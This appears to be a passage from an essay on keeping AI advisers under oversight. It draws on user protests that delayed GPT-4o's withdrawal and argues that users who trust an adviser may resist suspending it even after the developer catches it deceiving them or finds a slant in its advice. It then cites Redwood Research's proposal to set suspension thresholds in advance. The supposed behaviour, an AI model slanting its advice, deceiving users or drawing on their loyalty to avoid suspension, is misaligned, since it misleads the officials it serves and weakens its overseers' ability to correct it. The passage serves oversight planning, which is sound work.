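The protests show that users can delay a withdrawal. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT about six months after first trying to. The second round of protests came from a very small share of users, but with hundreds of millions of users, even 0.1% is hundreds of thousands of people. Because GPT-4o was merely out of date, the delay did little to endanger anyone else. A misaligned adviser left in use for another six months would answer two hundred more of the official's questions.

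It is uncertain whether people would defend a model as strongly if its developer announced that it had caught the model deceiving them. Many would probably give it up at once. But the evidence for a slant is statistical and open to innocent explanations, so even if the model said nothing in its own defence, a user who trusts it could sincerely conclude that the developer was mistaken or wanted to save money.

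This strengthens Redwood Research's case for deciding in advance. Before it starts using an adviser, a department could agree how large a slant would lead it to suspend the adviser and who would decide. Somebody who doesn't use the adviser would be a sensible choice.
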